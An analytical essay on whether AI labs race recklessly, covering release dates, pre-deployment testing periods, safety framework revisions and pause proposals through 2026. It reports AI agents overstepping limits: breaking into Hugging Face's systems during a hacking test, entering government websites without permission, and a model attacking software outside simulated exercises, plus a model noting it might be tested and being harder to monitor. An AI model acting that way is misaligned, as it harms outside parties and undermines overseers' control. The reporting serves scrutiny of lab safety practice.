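Release dates are a good place to start testing whether labs are racing recklessly, because anyone can compare the dates of two launches. But a suspicious date proves little by itself. It takes separate evidence to show that a rival changed the date, that the lab cut safety work to meet it, and that the model went on to hurt someone. A company can rush out a product without skipping a test, and a lab that does skip one may still have been racing recklessly even if the model hurts no one.

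### Two chatbots in 2022

Anthropic had just trained its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. According to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei knew that releasing Claude could bring the company fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences and kept it private while his staff continued testing it. Years later, he said on a podcast that he had feared setting off an arms race, and called the decision "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). NDTV adds that he thought an early launch could have pushed other companies to release models without proper safety checks.

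Most of this evidence comes from Amodei, whose company has a commercial interest in looking careful, but a company that cared only about being first would have launched.

OpenAI's staff had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4, which was nearly ready after months of testing and due in early 2023. That November, an executive surprised them by saying that OpenAI would release a free chatbot in two weeks, based on the older and much weaker GPT-3.5, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage GPT-4 with their own chatbots. Some employees thought the company was rushing out an unfinished product, according to an anniversary article quoted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Chief executive Sam Altman went ahead, hoping to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the chatbot.

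Insiders' accounts therefore support the claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did because it feared rivals. The evidence that it cut safety work is weaker. Two weeks is a short time to prepare a product for the public, but the underlying model was old, and OpenAI kept testing GPT-4, which was more capable and so potentially more dangerous. The harms reported in Techyes (2024) are complaints about accuracy and bias, and cheating that led some schools to ban the chatbot, though another month of testing would probably have done little to stop pupils from cheating.

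OpenAI also had an argument for releasing early. On launch day Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo" with many limitations, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. According to Capital Brief, OpenAI wanted to "drip feed" public awareness of how advanced AI had become, and to collect data on how people used it. The reasoning is that no lab can foresee every use and abuse of a model through internal testing. If it releases a fairly weak model first, its engineers can find and fix problems while they are still small, and schools and lawmakers get some practice before a stronger model arrives.

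The argument for gradual release is reasonable, and it might have justified the launch even if OpenAI had no competitors. But it depends on the lab controlling the size and pace of the steps. The highest estimate among OpenAI's employees was 100,000 users, and ChatGPT reached 100 million within two months. The launch also caused other companies to hurry, which Amodei had feared and which the argument doesn't take into account.

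Anthropic's restraint did little to prevent this. OpenAI's executives worried that another company might have a chatbot ready, and Anthropic did. Amodei's decision to hold Claude back could not reassure competitors who had no way of knowing about it or how long it would last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, firms find it hard to keep a truce when each can develop AI systems in secret.

### Bing, Bard and the months before GPT-4

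Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. The following month it added the chatbot technology to its search engine, Bing, as Fox Business recalls in *ChatGPT's wild first year*. Google announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft's event. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns.

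Of the two, Bard is much stronger evidence of reckless racing, because Google rushed it out to respond to a rival, despite the staff objections that Lovely reported. The documented damage was mostly to Google's reputation and shareholders.

Microsoft's case is different because it was the challenger. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". He doesn't sound as though he would have preferred a mutual slowdown. If he wouldn't have, Microsoft was just attacking a richer rival's main business, with some embarrassing results. The public might reasonably dislike what both companies did, but only Google looks as though competition pushed it into something it would have avoided.

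GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is often cited as an example of patience. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published testing periods for frontier models and was compiled with Claude's help and some checking by hand. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. It released the model in early 2023, as planned, so the competitive worries that hurried ChatGPT don't seem to have hurried GPT-4.

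However, the seven months are counted from when OpenAI began recruiting the experts, and it didn't say how long each of them had with the model. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft also revealed that Bing's chatbot, which had told a columnist to leave his wife, had been running on it all along. Some members of the public had therefore used the most patiently tested model of its time several weeks before its launch.

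### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, under which staff check a model for catastrophic risks before release. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that testers compressed these checks into one week despite complaints from employees. Windows Central reported that OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

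The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI itself. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that the launch date had squeezed the timing and that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that the launch had been stressful but said the company had not cut corners. Both statements can be true if the team ran every planned test in a hurry. The staff expected GPT-4o to pass, but complained that the company had committed to a date by inviting guests before anyone had the results.

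OpenAI squeezed its catastrophic-risk evaluations into the "single week", but other testing went on for longer. According to the system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's tests and risks, outside experts had been testing versions of GPT-4o by attacking them since early March, about ten weeks before the launch.

Google's annual developer conference opened on 14 May, one day after OpenAI's event. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day. They say he cut months of planned safety work to a week and so released a model that encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

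This is the only early case in which anyone alleges every step from a rival's plans to a death, but only the claim that testing was compressed has independent support. Even if Altman did move the date, that would not show that the haste led to the death. The compressed evaluations concerned dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would probably not have shown how the model treats a distressed teenager after months of conversation. The family would have to show that OpenAI had planned tests of that kind, or would have added them if it had taken longer.

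### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now normally gave safety testers days rather than the months it had once allowed, according to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and that one tester called the shorter testing reckless when the company should be getting more cautious. Another tester, quoted in the EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, said testing had been more thorough when the technology "was less important".

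OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. A lab can run thousands of automated questions overnight, so a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. But testers sometimes need to invent an experiment for a behaviour they haven't seen before, and that still takes people time. In January 2026, Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February.

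The published periods for outside testers, mostly from miclchen's list, don't show a simple decline.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
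| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report |

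METR, which measures how well models work on their own, got more time with OpenAI's models after early 2025. The o3 entry seems to conflict with the Financial Times, whose sources said that model got less than a week of testing. Both accounts may be right, because a lab can give one group three weeks and another group three days. The table omits the labs' own internal tests and the many models with no published testing period.

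Even so, these periods are short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most serious risks. GPT-5 came closest. METR got access four weeks before launch and spent three of those weeks evaluating it.

Anthropic didn't give outsiders more time than OpenAI did, despite its more cautious reputation. It described its arrangement with testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, as "fairly short notice". This fits Dan Hendrycks's view that good intentions matter little under competitive pressure. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that software companies finish products late and leave testers whatever time remains before the launch date. The table doesn't show that testing periods shrank when a rival was about to launch, so we can't use it to choose between these explanations.

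### Missing papers and a second "code red"

In 2025 some labs released models without the documents outsiders needed to check the testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no technical safety report for it, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone in March, calling the release experimental, and published its model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. The practice continued into 2026, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the more powerful Pro version.

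A lab that publishes a model's card late, or never, may still have tested the model carefully. It might be slow to write up the work because customers are waiting for the model and hardly anyone is waiting for the card. That would be a small instance of Lovely's prediction that labs neglect the safety work customers don't notice. But we can't tell from late or missing cards whether a rival affected the release date.

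The clearest later example of a rival changing a lab's plans came in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 in November to very good reviews, and Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff, three years after Google used the same phrase about ChatGPT. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising and assistants for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

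Altman's memo is direct evidence that competition changed what OpenAI worked on. It is less clear whether competition changed the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped but was not the reason the model came out that week. The projects Altman postponed were mainly new products and ways to make money, so a lab under pressure can evidently give up revenue before it cuts safety tests. Armstrong and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, in which teams can gain speed only by dropping precautions.

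The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is better evidence of unfinished safety work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, had tested the model's protections against misuse for hacking. OpenAI fixed a problem and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. But OpenAI released that version even though the institute could not test it properly, as Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe. The fix may have worked, but a lab that put verification first would have waited for the institute to check it.

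### The delays of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular website for sharing models. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and went outside their assigned task. The break-in harmed an outside company before any release, and longer testing would not have prevented it because the test itself was insecure.

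OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and said that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The extra monitoring alone, a precaution a lab might be tempted to drop, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

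Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The day before, a US senator had written to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand information about their security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the development and release over several weeks, and it judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

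OpenAI's delay of Astra counts against the simplest version of the racing story, because the company expected the model to put it in the lead. When OpenAI released Astra, it said it had overtaken Anthropic, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. OpenAI also used the delay for real safety work. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into off-limits systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

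The several weeks of delay apparently did not give outside testers much time with Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days with the model, and full-speed access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. Astra's reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of bad behaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

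The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The internet was simulated, so nobody was harmed. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra took actions such as attacking open-source software outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but released the model because other tests suggested that it was more likely to respect safety restrictions. A lab with no rivals might have made a different judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, but OpenAI didn't mention a rival when it gave its reasons.

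OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission.

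It is hard to tell whether OpenAI did this out of caution or because people were watching. The announcement came one day before both a planned meeting between AI executives and President Trump and OpenAI's own developer conference. Altman and other industry leaders were already calling for a slowdown. Whatever its motive, OpenAI gave up the chance to show off a new flagship at the conference, and a lab concerned only with its place in the race would probably have found a way to launch.

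OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after releasing GPT-6 and 50 days after holding back GPT-6.1. SecureBio, which tests models for help with biological weapons, had received access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a problem with an early version running without the separate filters that OpenAI puts around its models. Without those filters, earlier models had refused requests for help in evading the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials, but this one rarely did. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The version with full protections had refused throughout, so the fault probably never endangered the public.

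Frequent small releases may spare society a shock, but they also create more chances for something to break, so each one needs its own check. A lab can argue that a model only a little stronger than the last needs less testing, since most of what testers learned about the old one still applies. SecureBio found no clear jump in GPT-6.2's biological capabilities, yet the early version had lost a safeguard that its predecessors had.

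### What does delay cost?

The labs also argue that waiting lets a less careful rival take the lead. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* describes how Anthropic wrote a version of this argument into its safety policy in early 2026, when it made its promise to hold back dangerous models depend on having a significant lead. A lab that gives this reason concedes that competition affects its release dates, but argues that everyone is safer when it keeps up.

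Anthropic's experience in 2022 supports the reply to some extent. It held Claude back for a few months, which may have had some benefits but didn't slow the race. OpenAI launched first, won over the public and started the contest Amodei had wanted to avoid.

But the argument works only if the lab making it is more careful than whoever would replace it, and every lab can believe that about itself. The published testing periods give little support to that claim from either Anthropic or OpenAI. The argument also works only if a short delay is enough to lose the lead. OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks in the summer of 2026, while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic, and could still present it in September as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Another two weeks for Apollo might have set OpenAI back very little.

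## Have the labs kept their safety commitments when rivals moved ahead?

When OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026, it was applying a rule it had published long before it built the model. The rule is part of its safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards a lab requires at each level of model capability. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three were voluntary, so a lab could rewrite commitments it found too burdensome, and the rewrites are evidence of how competition affects safety commitments.

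### One threshold and its safeguard

A framework is a set of conditional promises. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the lab must have certain protections in place before going further. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches one such threshold when it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and cause a catastrophe with them.

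Reaching the threshold triggers a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Separate AI models called classifiers check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic exempts only trusted users from these checks and pays outsiders to look for ways around them. It also tightens security around the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

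It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't call them safe, but the results don't show that they are dangerous either. The company supported a laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. In doubtful cases Anthropic has applied the safeguards anyway. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost.

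Anthropic therefore kept that promise, though it had narrowed it in the same month. Its policy had previously made an explicit exception only for insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, extended the exception to any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting past the classifiers. This may be right, but the timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic's security met the earlier standard.

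Earlier revisions had also loosened the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the longest permitted gap between full evaluations from three months to six, after admitting it had finished one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained both changes as practical improvements and did not mention rivals. Competition may have prompted the changes, but Anthropic may also have found that its first rules were clumsy.

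### Exceptions for careless rivals

The clauses about other developers are more direct evidence. Anthropic's 2023 policy, the strictest, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, treats this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

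In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind included a similar condition in its February 2025 framework. It argued that some safeguards protect society only if the whole field adopts them, so its own adoption might depend on what other organisations did.

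OpenAI followed in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would stay more protective than the other developer.

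Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. Critics also complained that the same revision changed testing for disinformation from a requirement to something OpenAI would only consider. That change had nothing to do with a rival's release, so competition can't fully explain weaker frameworks.

The reasoning behind these exceptions works for some dangers. Someone who wants to make a poison will use whichever chatbot helps most, so once one lab offers an unguarded model, strict safeguards at other labs stop few criminals and obstruct many legitimate chemists. The reasoning works badly when the danger is a lab losing control of its own model, because each careless lab adds a separate risk. Suppose one lab has a 5 percent risk of such an accident and a careful rival has a 1 percent risk, independently. The chance of at least one accident is 5.95 percent. If the careful lab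 relaxes to match the other, the chance rises to 9.75 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out that change if OpenAI judged its own case honestly.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Its main reason was what it called a collective action problem. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, so if one lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the paused lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

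Anthropic also gave reasons that did not involve rivals. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and governments had turned towards economic growth and competitiveness. It also said that some of the safeguards it expected to need later might be impossible for any company to build alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels in ways that were easy to meet, but it says it chose not to because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

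Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. It counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay its own until it can contain the risk as well as they do.

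Neither promise applies when a careless rival is level or ahead, which is when racing is most dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, firms can keep a truce because each will speed up if the other breaks it, so this omission isn't necessarily a flaw. Anthropic's policy is closer to such a truce than OpenAI's clause is, because it commits Anthropic to match a competitor's better safeguards, while OpenAI's clause only allows OpenAI to respond to worse ones. But Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in, and its policy requires "clear" or "strong" evidence before it must delay, so it can carry on when it is unsure.

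In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some of them now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not carry on past the point at which it had promised to pause. It wrote in February that the situation it feared, with a careful lab stopped and careless ones advancing, "has not yet arisen". The racing diagnosis predicts that labs weaken promises that hold them back once rivals move ahead, but Anthropic weakened this one in case rivals moved ahead. That distinction is of little help to anyone who relied on the promise. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would set the lab back, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment before then, for the stated reason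 that pausing would set it back. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as every company is.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with more openness. It now publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

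METR examined one of those reports in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

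A month later METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a lab worried about a race, but it means that competition weakens the outside scrutiny Anthropic had offered as a partial substitute for the promise to pause.

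The harshest public criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns against AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). More than a thousand people had signed within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

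Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because it published the February change with a long explanation. The charge about lobbying comes without an example. Signatories include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement to build it faster. They would be unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. A few signatories have their own AI businesses, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The list shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but adds no new evidence about its conduct.

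The statement singles out Anthropic because the company markets itself as the safe choice, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had allowed themselves similar exceptions.

### OpenAI pauses while behind

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the view that a lab will never slow down alone. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company's September pause in training was its second in three months, and that it said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

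OpenAI was also losing to Anthropic commercially. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu Xiaojie (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $6.7 billion and Anthropic's at more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter, and some shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI had strong reason to invoke its exception for careless rivals, but it slowed down instead.

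There are less flattering explanations for the pauses. Liu also reports online sceptics who suspected marketing, or who thought "paused for safety" might become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether safety was the real reason. And after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to satisfy lawmakers and had a selfish interest in preventing a repeat. Even so, the pauses show that a lab can voluntarily accept some delay when the danger is recent, public and its own fault, though not that it would accept a delay long enough to put it permanently behind.

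In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected labs to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). After Amodei's call for pacing, Anthropic promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its own risk staff have.

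### A limit measured in perplexity

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the fullest proposal on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

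Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called Altman and Brockman's essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

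OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023 that leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year, with an international authority to inspect them. The 2026 version has a more definite way to measure progress but no inspector.

That measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At 1/3, the loss is 1.10 and the perplexity is 3, so lower scores are better. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity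 falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but admits he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

David Manheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that the score depends on how a lab divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 24 on the same paragraph. If one lab splits the paragraph into 12 tokens, its loss per token is 2. If the other splits it into 16, its loss per token is 1.5, so its model seems better. Manheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would fix that particular problem.

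Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the exchange and offered to collaborate. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Labs measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. A lab at the limit could therefore keep improving its models by moving its chips to the later stage. OpenAI had paused that stage over safety, so a limit that encouraged more of it could do harm.

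Both companies have now published figures that labs usually keep secret. This is a small concession, but any pacing agreement would require more disclosures like it.

### Race or cartel?

When the danger is serious but stopping alone would put any firm at too great a disadvantage, a race model predicts that firms will want joint restraint without promising to hold back alone. Anthropic's conduct fits this closely. In February it gave up its promise to pause alone, and by September it was asking everyone to slow down together. OpenAI's conduct fits less well because of its pauses.

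The same wish could serve established companies. A lab that already sells a leading model might like a halt because it could keep charging for that model without paying to train the next. A lab with OpenAI's losses might like it even more. Economists would call this a cartel, in which competitors agree to improve their products more slowly and all save money. It would also be development fettering if the agreement blocked acceptably safe improvements.

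The details of a limit would help to distinguish the two motives. A fixed capability limit constrains the leaders first and lets weaker labs catch up, so a leader that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to want one. But if exceeding the limit required safety evidence that only a very rich company could assemble, the leaders would eventually exceed it and the newcomers might not. Altman and Brockman's proposal is too vague to tell which kind of limit they mean. Their essay also praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

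The labs' lobbying on binding rules gives some evidence of what they want from rules that others enforce. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. OpenAI's later *AI progress and recommendations* says that most developers, open-source models and uses of present-day AI should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and that the technology should not have to face "a 50-state patchwork". OpenAI seems to be asking for shared restraint in general while resisting a particular law. Its position is hard to describe as a plan to shut out newcomers, because it would spare small companies as well as large ones.

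Anthropic has been friendlier to state rules, though not all of them. It asked California's legislators to soften SB 1047 by removing penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That endorsement was at most mildly self-serving, because the law's heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic also says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. The more plausible complaint is that SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, while its rivals had to catch up.

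SB 53 requires a lab to publish its safety commitments but lets it choose what they are, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. A binding limit on capability would need a government willing to enforce it. In September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

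## What do the departures of safety staff show?

No government enforces the labs' promises, so outsiders often learn that a lab has broken one only because an employee tells them. Many of these employees have already resigned. Their testimony gives an inside view of the race, but it comes from people who chose to leave and to speak, and some now work for a competitor.

### The Superalignment team

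In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they admitted that existing methods would not be enough, because those methods rely on people judging a model's answers. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to let it do much of the remaining work. To check its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them.

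OpenAI wanted its Superalignment team to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI in four years, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team after ten months. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to 20 percent. Researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

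The promise was vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which could become a small share of the total as the company bought more, and it set no schedule. Spread evenly over four years, it amounted to 5 percent a year, or a little over 4 percent by the time the team closed. Giving the team far less than 20 percent by then would therefore not necessarily have broken the promise. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

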